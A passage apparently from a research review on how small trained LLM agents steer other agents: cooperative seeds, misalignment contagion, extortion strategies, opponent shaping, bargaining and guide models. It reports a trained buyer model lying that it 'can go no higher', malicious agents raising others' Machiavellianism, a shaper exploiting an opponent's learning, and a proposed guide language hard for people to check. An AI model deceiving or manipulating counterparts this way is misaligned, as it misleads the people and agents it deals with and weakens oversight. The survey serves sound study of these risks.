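The two estimates are within 3 points of each other, and they needn't match exactly because the score gives more weight to the late rounds. On this reading, teams with muted seeds cooperated at least as often as teams whose seeds could argue. The test would then not support the claim that arguments cause the effect, and the split into 13 and 24 points would be an artifact of averaging over both teams.

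This is an inference from the published numbers, and only each team's separate choices could confirm it. But the alternative is hard to believe, because seeds that held a majority and had just announced a vote for cooperation would have had to defect half the time and twice produce a combined score of exactly zero.

A muted seed can still influence the others, because they learn from its announcement that one member intends to cooperate. In Laustsen and colleagues' labelling experiments, a label alone was often enough to influence a model.

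The experimenters also counted unmodified agents that changed their intended vote after the discussion. With one seed, 61 changes went toward cooperation and 28 toward defection. With four seeds and one unmodified teammate, 37 went toward cooperation and none toward defection. These counts are better evidence because they exclude the seeds' own votes. But there is no matching count for teams without a seed, where discussion alone might also move votes in one direction.

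### After the seeds leave

Hsing and colleagues then replaced the seeds with unmodified agents to see whether cooperation would last. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had had one seed, from 98.1% to 69.0% in those that had had two, and from 100% to 82.5% in those that had had three. All three rates after the replacement were still well above the 24.8% in teams that never had a seed.

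The software had deleted the seeds' arguments, so the remaining agents could no longer see them, but they could see a record of rounds in which their team had cooperated. They may have continued that pattern without accepting any reason for it. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this from persuasion. Testing the agents in a new game with an empty record would distinguish the two.

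Persistence also varied with the story. Cooperation held almost perfectly in the stories about vaccines and AI safety research, but fell sharply in the bare game and in a story about an election. The comparison figure of 24.8% comes from a different set of stories. Without a baseline without seed agents for each story, some of the persistence could be the rate at which Qwen agents cooperate anyway when the subject is vaccines.

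### Games without a team vote

A public-goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone, avoids the problem of the vote. Hsing and colleagues measured only what the unmodified agents gave. These agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 with no seeds to 65.8 with one, 69.5 with two, 71.8 with three and 73.4 with four.

This is the clearest evidence in the paper that seeds change what other agents do. The first seed added about 7 points, far less than the 37 in the team game. The game doesn't show whether the unmodified agents responded to the seeds' arguments or to their contributions.

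Sugarscape is a simulated trading world used to test influence between pairs of agents. A hundred agents move around a grid and gather sugar and spice, both of which they need to survive. Half use up sugar quickly and the other half use up spice quickly, so most have to trade. When two agents meet, they negotiate privately, and either can break the deal afterward.

In the paper's best-known Sugarscape result, a population made up entirely of trained agents completed trades in 91.5% of encounters, compared with 21.6% for unmodified agents, although both groups were prompted to exploit others. The trained disposition thus carried over to a very different game and persisted despite the prompt. This result doesn't show whether the disposition spreads, because the trained population included no unmodified agents.

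A second experiment mixed trained agents, which also had altruistic prompts, into a neutral population. The table shows how often two neutral agents completed a trade with each other.

| Trained agents (%) | Whole simulation (%) | Steps 61–80 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 34.5 | 9.7 |
| 40 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| 50 | 38.2 | 55.3 |

Neutral agents completed trades in 76–83% of their encounters with altruists. Their completion rate with each other barely rose until altruists made up half the population, and even then the average over the whole simulation rose by less than 4 points. The difference was larger late in the simulation, but it is probably based on few agents, since three-quarters of a purely neutral population starved and the rest began dying of old age after step 60.

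Hsing and colleagues attribute the threshold to the balance between completed and rejected trades. In their simulation, a completed trade makes an agent somewhat more altruistic and a rejected one makes it somewhat more selfish. An altruist can improve only the encounters it takes part in, whereas a seed in a team discussion reaches everyone at once. This explanation fits the results and suggests that a few seeds would do little on an open network where agents mostly interact in private.

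### Mixed groups that can't talk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of cooperative agents in groups that did not converse. Six players started with 40 units each and contributed 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

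Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the copies, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which left the pool just short. A measure based only on group success would count this as strong influence, even though Qwen3-235B didn't change any of the other five agents' decisions.

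Generous players could even reduce cooperation. Grok 4.20 regularly contributed far more than its share, and most other models gave less as the number of Grok players rose. With five Grok players in the group, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units, about half its usual amount. This is compatible with the public-goods result from Hsing and colleagues because the incentives differ. Contributions beyond the pool's target are worthless here, so one player's generosity gives the others a reason to stop contributing.

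Large groups of agents that didn't communicate were harder to keep cooperative. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies as code, prompting them to make half the strategies serve the group and half serve themselves. In a public-goods game, welfare collapsed among strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini once the share of group-minded strategies fell to around 40%. Strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well even when all of them were meant to be selfish.

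They then simulated users who copy whichever setup earns more. In groups of four, group-minded strategies ended up as 18–56% of the population, depending on the game. In groups of 64, they fell to 9–19%, and welfare dropped to 4–23% of the possible range. Cooperation was harder to sustain in larger groups here, although a talking seed was more effective in larger teams.

The imitation results point to a practical weakness of seeds. In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, a player that contributes less than another in its group always earns more than that player, so a cooperative seed will tend to look like a poor performer. If the people running the agents keep the setups with the highest scores, they will remove the seeds unless someone decides to protect them.

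The underlying model can also matter more than the mix of dispositions. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated fishing communities that began with altruistic norms, selfish norms or an even mix of the two. When fish were plentiful, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long a community survived, and the starting norms explained 2%. Altruistic communities of smaller models sometimes starved because they caught too little. When fish were scarce, starting with altruistic norms helped larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but communities of smaller models collapsed early whatever their norms. Spreading a cooperative norm therefore has limited use if the agents that receive it can't work out how to follow it.

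### Misalignment contagion

If one agent can spread defection, ordinary contact with badly behaved agents might also change how a model behaves. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) call this misalignment contagion in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*. They had three agents play five rounds of a social dilemma, with a short conversation before each decision. They used prompts instead of fine-tuning, making one agent malicious and one benevolent, and telling the third, the default agent, only that it was a competitive player. In a second condition, all three had the default prompt.

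Before and after each game, the default agent answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (willingness to manipulate others for gain). The table shows the change in its Machiavellianism score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | All three default | With a malicious and a benevolent player |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
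| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Only the difference between the columns can reflect the influence of the other players. DeepSeek's score rose even among identical default players, so competing was enough to change its answers. The malicious player seems to have had a large effect on Llama, a smaller one on DeepSeek and almost none on the other two. All four models have at least 70 billion parameters, so a large parameter count did not reliably protect a model from this influence. However, the malicious agent ran on the same model as the others, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent running on a smaller model could do.

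Chang and colleagues first tried to prevent the drift by repeating the default agent's original instructions before every turn, but this made the drift worse. Llama's Machiavellianism score rose by 0.45 instead of 0.36, and DeepSeek's by 0.38 instead of 0.25. They argue that the instructions leave out much of what makes a model cooperative, such as the agreeableness it acquired in training. A simpler explanation may be that the repeated instructions describe the agent as a competitive player.

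Their alternative, steering with implicit traits, first finds traits that the model already expresses strongly before the game. During play, the software adds statements that match those traits, such as one about the importance of treating people kindly. With these additions, Llama's Machiavellianism rose by only 0.04, and DeepSeek's fell by 0.02. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, so a company could use it with a commercial model.

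The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the added statements come from the same collection as the test questions. A model that has just read that it values kindness will probably say so when asked. The scores are also based on what agents say about themselves, so showing that the method stops harmful influence would require measuring whether protected agents defect less, especially against partners that cooperate.

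### A test on frontier models

None of these experiments places a small fine-tuned seed in a group of frontier models. The closest uses a team of Mistral agents, whose underlying model was released in early 2025 and has 1.7 times the seed's parameters. A useful test would keep the seed at about 14 billion parameters and vary the model used for the unmodified majority, preferably across several sizes of one model family and then across the strongest models available.

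The experimenters should count only the choices of the unmodified agents. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by placing prompted cooperators among unprompted agents in a group of five and reporting results for the two kinds separately. Each agent could also record a private choice before and after the discussion, as in the count of changed votes, and agents in groups without a modified agent could do the same for comparison.

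Replacing the seed with other agents would show what its training adds. The replacements could be a script that always votes to cooperate and gives no reasons, the original 14-billion-parameter model with a cooperative prompt, and a frontier model with the same prompt. If the script does as well as the seed, the group is responding to a vote or an example. If the prompted small model does as well, the fine-tuning is unnecessary.

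The agents' instructions need equal care because they can greatly change how much an agent contributes. Huynh and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18 units on average in a game with no risk, where contributing was pure waste. When told that only its own final payoff mattered, it contributed 0.3. A seed that keeps agents cooperating under that instruction has changed their decisions against a clear incentive, while one that succeeds only when the instructions ask for the best combined result has mostly helped its teammates understand the instructions correctly.

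Frontier models may also cooperate so much in some games that a cooperative seed could add little. A defecting seed would then be the more informative test, and the more important one for security. In other games, the models may cooperate little to begin with. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length tend to become free-riders in public-goods games, so a cooperative seed could have difficulty influencing a group made up mostly of such models.

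Experiments could also vary the language agents use. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) ran 1,584 group simulations in 16 languages, using prompts rather than fine-tuning. Instructions meant to make agents safe improved group behaviour in English for all three models tested, but made it worse in Japanese for Llama.

Finally, the test needs more games. Results for Mistral teams typically varied by about 15 points between runs. If that figure is a standard deviation, reliably detecting a 10-point effect takes roughly 35 games per condition, but Hsing and colleagues ran five.

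## Bargaining and repeated games: influence through strategy

The cooperative agents that Hsing and colleagues trained argued their case before each vote. An agent can also steer another through incentives, without convincing it of anything, as the sellers that matched each other's prices did. It only has to act predictably and let the other agent work out its best response.

### Commitment

A player commits by visibly giving up some of its own options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose both get 0 points if they crash and 2 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel straight ahead leaves the other a choice between 1 point for swerving and 0 for crashing, so the other swerves.

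In a game of chicken, a short script could lock the wheel as well as a frontier model could, though the drivers crash if both lock their wheels. The tactic works only if the other driver notices the lock in time, believes it and cares about the points, so an opponent that reasons well may be easier to influence this way than one that reasons badly.

Language models don't always respond to their bargaining position as this theory assumes. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave agents in a sale negotiation strong or weak positions by varying their alternatives and time pressure. Weak sellers still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more from strong positions than from weak ones. A model that ignores its own position may also ignore a commitment, although the models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are no longer recent.

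### Extortion by a fixed rule

In repeated games, a player can get a similar effect from a rule that depends only on the previous round. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) derives such rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table shows one of these rules.

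| Last round | Own points | Other's points | (own − 1) − 3 × (other − 1) | Chance of cooperating next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only the other defected | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the rule-follower defected | 5 | 0 | +7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the rule-follower's chance of cooperating next minus its previous move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the value is 11/13 − 1 = −4/26.

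In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. Over a long game, the rule-follower's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes must average zero. The fourth column must then average zero as well, which means that

(own score − 1) = 3 × (other's score − 1),

whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson prove this by choosing the four probabilities so that a certain determinant is zero, and they call such rules zero-determinant strategies.

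Under this equation, the other player can raise its own score only by raising the rule-follower's three times as much. Its best reply is to cooperate in every round. The rule-follower then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 41/11, or about 3.73 points, while the other player averages 21/11, or about 1.91. If both always cooperated, each would average 3. If the other player always defects, the two soon reach mutual defection and then get 1 point each per round.

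Making the rule greedier has limited benefit. With a factor of 5 instead of 3, the rule-follower's best score is 3.94 and the other player's is 1.59. As the factor grows, the rule-follower's best score approaches 13/3, but the other player's approaches 1, which it could get by defecting, so its incentive to cooperate disappears.

A longer memory doesn't help the other player. Press and Dyson prove that any strategy based on a long history gives the same scores against this rule as some strategy based only on the last round. A larger model that can keep thousands of rounds in its context therefore can't use them to get scores that violate the equation.

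### When the other player refuses

A player who refuses to cooperate with the rule-follower loses about 0.9 points a round, while the rule-follower loses about 2.7. Whether refusal makes sense depends on whether the rule can change. If someone is watching the results and might switch to a fairer rule, the game becomes an ultimatum game, where one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. If a script runs the rule and nobody is watching, refusal gains nothing. Recognizing the rule therefore helps only a player that can keep refusing until someone changes it, or that can find another partner.

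People often resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortionate co-players outscored each person they played, but they earned less than the generous ones because people withheld full cooperation.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found the opposite. The games were longer and participants knew they were playing a computer, and more than half of the extortionate players earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid. The two experiments fit the theory, since punishing a program that can't respond makes little sense. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try extortion themselves.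 It worked only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

The rule also fails against a copy of itself. If each player enforces the equation in its own favour, the only scores that satisfy both equations are 1 for each player. This helps explain why such rules do badly in populations where successful strategies spread. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) shows that they are unstable there and that recognizing opponents gives them only a short-lived advantage.

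All of these experiments used human participants. A language model that maximizes only its own score should accept the poor terms if it has identified its opponent as a fixed script. A model trained to favor fair outcomes might refuse them, as people did.

### Shaping how another agent learns

Extortion works without threats or explanation against a player that learns by trial and error. In simulations by Press and Dyson, a player that kept making small changes to its strategy that raised its own score always ended up giving the extortioner the maximum score. They also showed that another type of fixed rule can set the other player's score anywhere between 1 and 3. Someone who switched between such rules could reward chosen behaviour and so guide what the other player learns.

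In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its moves for their effect on another agent's learning. LOLA, a 2018 method, built the opponent's learning rule into the agent's own updates, but it requires knowing that rule and looks only one update ahead. Later methods let the agent play through many of the opponent's updates and learn from its total reward across them.

ShapeLLM applies the second approach to language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025; ICLR 2026) describes experiments with two copies of Gemma 2, each with 2 billion parameters. The players chose moves by writing a single token and could not talk. One copy, the opponent, was an ordinary learner that saw the last round and updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a count of all earlier outcomes. It updated its weights only after five episodes,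 so its reward included the effect of its moves on the opponent's learning.

The experiments used five games. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Stag Hunt, hunting a stag gives the largest reward, but only if both players choose it, while hunting a hare gives a smaller but certain reward. The table shows average points per round after training.

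| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Chicken, early in training, the shaper almost stopped swerving, and the opponent learned to swerve. This is another case of commitment, but the opponent discovers it by losing rather than by seeing a locked wheel. Two ordinary learners also settled into a pattern where one always swerved, but which one varied from run to run.

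The result in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stranger, because the opponent ended up with 0.10 points a round when it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. An extortioner in Press and Dyson's sense has to leave the other player better off than that. The shaper first cooperated often enough to keep the opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less, and the opponent's training did not correct for this in time. The shaper therefore exploited a weakness in how the opponent learned, which a player that compared its options would not have.

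Shaping could also help both sides. In Stag Hunt, nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled for hares, while pairs with a shaper consistently learned to hunt stags. In the cooperative Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper's score is so high because the experimenters gave it an extra reward for mutual cooperation. The opponent had the ordinary payoffs but still learned to cooperate, and its score rose from 1.00 to 2.86. The shaper achieved this without the arguments that Hsing and colleagues' seed agents used.

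The shaping worked whichever move the opponent initially favoured. An ordinary learner did not become a shaper when given a fuller record of the game, so the advantage came from training across the opponent's updates.

Both players were the same small model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small model could shape a larger one. It also relied on an opponent whose weights changed after every episode. Deployed models usually adapt only within their context, and they lose what they learned when the software clears it. Garcia Segura and colleagues think the risk applies mainly to models that keep training on data from their own interactions. A developer who fine-tunes a large model on logs of its past negotiations would create such a model, though it would change much more slowly and its training data would mix many opponents.

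### What the weaker bargainer loses

Negotiation combines strategy with persuasion. If a buyer will pay up to *b* and a seller will accept no less than *s*, a deal at price *p* divides a surplus of *b* − *s*, and the buyer gets (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) of it. Either side can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

Early language models bargained badly. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 benchmark by Davidson and others in which models often accepted offers when better ones were available and failed to keep to consistent goals.

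*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that size helps. Its agents bargained over real products, from electronics to houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters played one another and DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller discounts as sellers.

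They also estimated how much a weak agent costs its user, using the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. The table shows the results when a weaker model took one side.

| Weaker model | Discount when it sells (%) | Change in average price (%) | Discount when it buys (%) | Change in average price (%) |
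|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4 | −14 | 3.0 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 | −8 | 3.1 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3 | −7 | 5.1 | +1 |

Weak sellers received about 9.5% less on average, and their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage because their costs stayed the same. The average price in these deals ranged from about $1.2 million to $1.5 million across pairings, so expensive items such as houses dominate the price changes.

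Some of the losses came from the small models' own mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when asked and then accepted a price above retail.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on belongings that people actually wanted to trade. It gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they would sell and buy. Their agents then bargained without supervision in four parallel markets. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

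For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent selling the same bicycle to the same buyer got $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. However, people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides.

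Only deals from an all-Opus market led to real exchanges, so the price differences come from deals that the agents agreed to but nobody carried out. The estimates could also be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively.

### When position outweighs ability

A stronger model has an advantage less reliably when the two models come from different developers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller over quantity and payment, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew what demand would be.

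Weak models again made more costly mistakes. The weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest tier in none. But using a stronger model did not always win a much larger share of the surplus. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell only from 37.9% to 35.2%. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept just 27% as a seller against other developers' best models, the worst result of the three.

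Each side's patience had the strongest influence on the division. The prompts gave both agents each side's discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after another round of bargaining. These factors explained 90% of the variation in the division that the experiment's design accounted for.

Bargaining theory predicts such an effect. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, where both sides know everything and take turns making offers, the first proposer's share is

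(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ the other side's. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the first proposer gets about 71%. If the two sides swap factors, it gets about 36%. The patient side gets more because it loses less by refusing, and the other side knows this.

This may explain why patience mattered so much here, while aggressive instructions had so little effect in Anthropic's experiment. A known difference in patience changes what each side loses if the talks drag on, which an aggressive tone doesn't do. A small agent with a patient owner or a good alternative could therefore get better terms from a larger model that has neither, if the larger model takes this into account.

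### Small negotiators trained on results

The outcome of a negotiation is a number, so a developer can reward a model directly for its share of the surplus. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. Its reward was its share of the surplus if it closed a deal and zero if it did not, with a penalty of 1 for offering more than its budget. It practised by negotiating for 802 products against an untrained copy of itself.

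The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, but sellers began to walk away and for a while it closed few deals. It then learned to concede more sensibly, and later lowered its opening offers again while still closing about 90% of possible deals. For one product listed at $70, with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. The trained model opened at $10 and got a price of $30 through a false commitment, telling the seller "I can go no higher" when it had $26 left in its budget.

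With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer scored 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer and −0.274 for the untrained Qwen3. The trained buyer closed only 75.0% of possible deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91.4%. The paper describes 0.408 as both the average reward and the share of the surplus on completed deals, but it can't be both if a quarter of the negotiations earned nothing. If it is the share on completed deals, the average over all possible deals would be about 0.31, still well above roughly 0.17 for GPT-5.4. This is the strongest result for a trained negotiator, but the model is large for a small agent, with 30 billion parameters, although it uses only about 3 billion of them per token.

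Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, tested smaller models against newer opponents. They trained four Gemma 4 models as sellers of contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as price, delivery and service. Each side valued the terms differently and had no access to the other's values. A seller scored 0 for its worst possible contract, 1 for its best and −0.3 for no deal. The sellers were trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

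| Seller | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2.3B | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4, 4.5B | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.52 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.50 | – |

The trained 12-billion-parameter model clearly beat both frontier models as a seller, but it had already matched them before training. The 4.5-billion-parameter model better shows what specialization can add, because it was well behind them before training and matched them afterward.

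These scores measure steering in a fairly strict sense because the buyers were the same in every comparison. The trained seller's gain over the untrained one therefore shows how far training changed the terms the buyers accepted. In negotiations that both sellers closed, the trained 12-billion-parameter seller gained 0.077 and the buyers lost 0.042. The other 0.035 of the seller's gain came from better contracts, in which each side conceded on terms it valued less.

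Part of the method seems to have been simply to open with specific terms. The 12-billion-parameter seller named them in its first message in 2.4% of negotiations before training and 76.6% afterwards. If the buyer had accepted those opening terms unchanged, the seller would have scored 0.74, and the final deals scored only about 0.13 lower. Tabacof and Joglekar did not test whether these openings caused the gain, and the 4.5-billion-parameter seller improved most while rarely using them. They also did not try a script that makes one fixed offer and waits, which would show how much of the result requires a language model.

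Small trained negotiators can also become too specialized, as one of Han and colleagues' persuaders did. A version of the 2.3-billion-parameter seller trained at a much higher learning rate practised only on GPT models and did far better against GPT-5.6 Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. Most of its messages also contained stray fragments of its formatted offers.

Training doesn't always improve both the price and the chance of a deal. When Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learning from examples roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then recovered the lost deals but gave back some of the surplus. Of the five frontier models they compared without this training, one led on both measures by opening aggressively and conceding gradually.

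The two studies in which small negotiators beat frontier models did not give the frontier models the same training. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained models of different sizes identically, at a lower learning rate, the gain rose from almost nothing at 2.3 billion parameters to 0.078 at 31 billion. The models also differed in architecture, and each was trained only once, but this suggests that a small negotiator's lead could disappear if its larger opponents were also trained to bargain.

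A larger model can also defend itself more easily, by refusing nearly every offer. When Liu and colleagues told their original seller to do this, the trained buyer's score fell from 0.77 to 0.12. The buyer still did better than GPT-5.4, which got nothing, but most of what it had learned depended on a seller that made concessions.

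## Small models trained to guide larger ones

A guide model is a small model trained to advise, criticize or direct a larger one whose weights stay fixed. The larger model can be instructed to take this advice, whereas buyers and sellers lose something by giving way. Developers build guides because most users of a frontier model can't retrain it but can change the text it receives.

### How a guide learns

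The guide reads a task and writes advice, and software adds the advice to the larger model's context. The larger model then does the task. A program scores the result, and training uses the score to adjust only the guide. For a task *x*, training maximizes the expected score

*J*(θ) = Σ π(*c* | *x*; θ) · *L*(*y* | *x*, *c*) · *R*(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over every possible piece of advice *c* and every possible output *y*. The first factor is the probability that the guide, with parameters θ, writes *c*. The second is the probability that the larger model responds with *y*, and *R* is the score.

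In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever turns a learner's actions into results. The guide's action is its advice, and the larger model turns that advice into a result, so the larger model is part of the guide's environment. The mathematics reflects this. Only the first factor depends on θ, so the gradient of *J* is the average of

*R*(*x*, *y*) · ∇ log π(*c* | *x*; θ),

which contains no derivative of the larger model. The trainer only has to send the larger model text and score what comes back.

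Trainers compare several pieces of advice for the same situation. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) sample 16 at a time. Suppose 4 of the 16 lead to success, scored 1, and the rest to failure, scored 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each successful piece gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the guide more likely to give the successful advice and less likely to give the rest. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the software discards the group, so the guide learns nothing from situations where its advice made no difference.

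### From hints to plans

*Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (2023) used a small model to write a separate hint for each input, such as keywords that a summary should contain. According to *ExecTune* (2026), another paper on guide models, the small model's training combined worked examples with reinforcement learning from the larger model's output. The 2023 paper also proposed that future guides might use a "machine language" that is less natural to people but conveys guidance better. Such a language would make the hints harder for people to check.

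*Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hint with a plan that breaks the task into subtasks. The system first appeared in *Matryoshka* (2024), with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the guide. The guide first imitated plans written by GPT-4, then wrote its own, which the larger model tried to carry out. Training raised the probability of plans that succeeded relative to plans for the same task that failed. The improved guide then wrote new plans, and the process repeated.

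In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 95.5% of 134 tasks with the trained guide and 81.3% with the untrained one. The best prompting-only method reached 88.1%. Judging by the percentages for each task type, training the guide added 19 successes, 16 of them in tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp. GPT-3.5 Turbo had completed only 2 of those 18 tasks with the untrained guide, so training seems mainly to have corrected one bad type of plan.

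The trained guide helped less when the larger model was already good at the task. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 91.1% with the trained guide and 86.4% with the best prompting method. On a harder version of the test, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.9% with the trained guide, 78.0% with the guide before its preference training, and 77.4% with prompting alone.

### Training on a cheap model, advising an expensive one

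In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, from scores alone, without expert examples. Training on 200 tasks, with 20 passes and 8 pieces of advice per task in each pass, takes 32,000 calls to the larger model, which would have cost too much with a frontier model. They therefore trained each adviser with a cheap model and then gave its advice to a frontier model.

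| Task and measure | Cheap model alone | With untrained adviser | With trained adviser | Frontier model alone | With trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, accuracy (%) | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Translation from Kalamang, score | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software repair, steps taken | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 31.7 | 26.3 |

The frontier models were GPT-5.2 for taxes, GPT-5 for translation and Gemini 3 Pro for software. The translation task used Kalamang, a language with very few written sources. Its score measures overlap with a reference text, and a human expert scores 51.6. In the software task, fewer steps are better as long as the repair works. The untrained adviser saved slightly more steps than the trained one, but it lowered the cheap model's repair rate from 61.2% to 52.6%, while the trained adviser left the rate unchanged.

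Asawa and colleagues also tried GEPA, a program that searches for one good prompt to use on every task, and gave it equal access to the scores. With GEPA, the cheap models scored 58.4% on taxes and 33.0 on translation, no better than they did alone. An adviser has an advantage over GEPA because it can write different advice for each case.

The tax result is less certain than it looks because the test had only 25 cases. GPT-5.2's gain of 18 points amounts to between four and five more correct returns per run. The adviser also cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 17%, not the 24.6% given in the paper's abstract, which is the figure for the cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

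When a developer can change the larger model's weights, training it directly works better than training a small adviser for it. Asawa and colleagues compared the two methods on translation with Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 31.2 alone, 39.0 with a trained 3-billion-parameter adviser and 42.4 after direct training. The adviser therefore gave about 70% of the improvement that direct training did.

### An agent that decides when to step in

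In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the guide also learns when to intervene. Advice given at fixed times may interrupt good work or come too late to prevent the harm from a mistake. The guide supervises an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Such agents often drift, for example by running three more searches about a film after the first one returned the name of the actress they need.

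After each step, the steering agent reads the question, the search agent's full history, the number of turns left and the actions available. It then answers yes or no to whether the next action will strongly influence the outcome. The software reads the probabilities of the two words and converts them into a priority *v* between 0 and 1. The chance of intervening is

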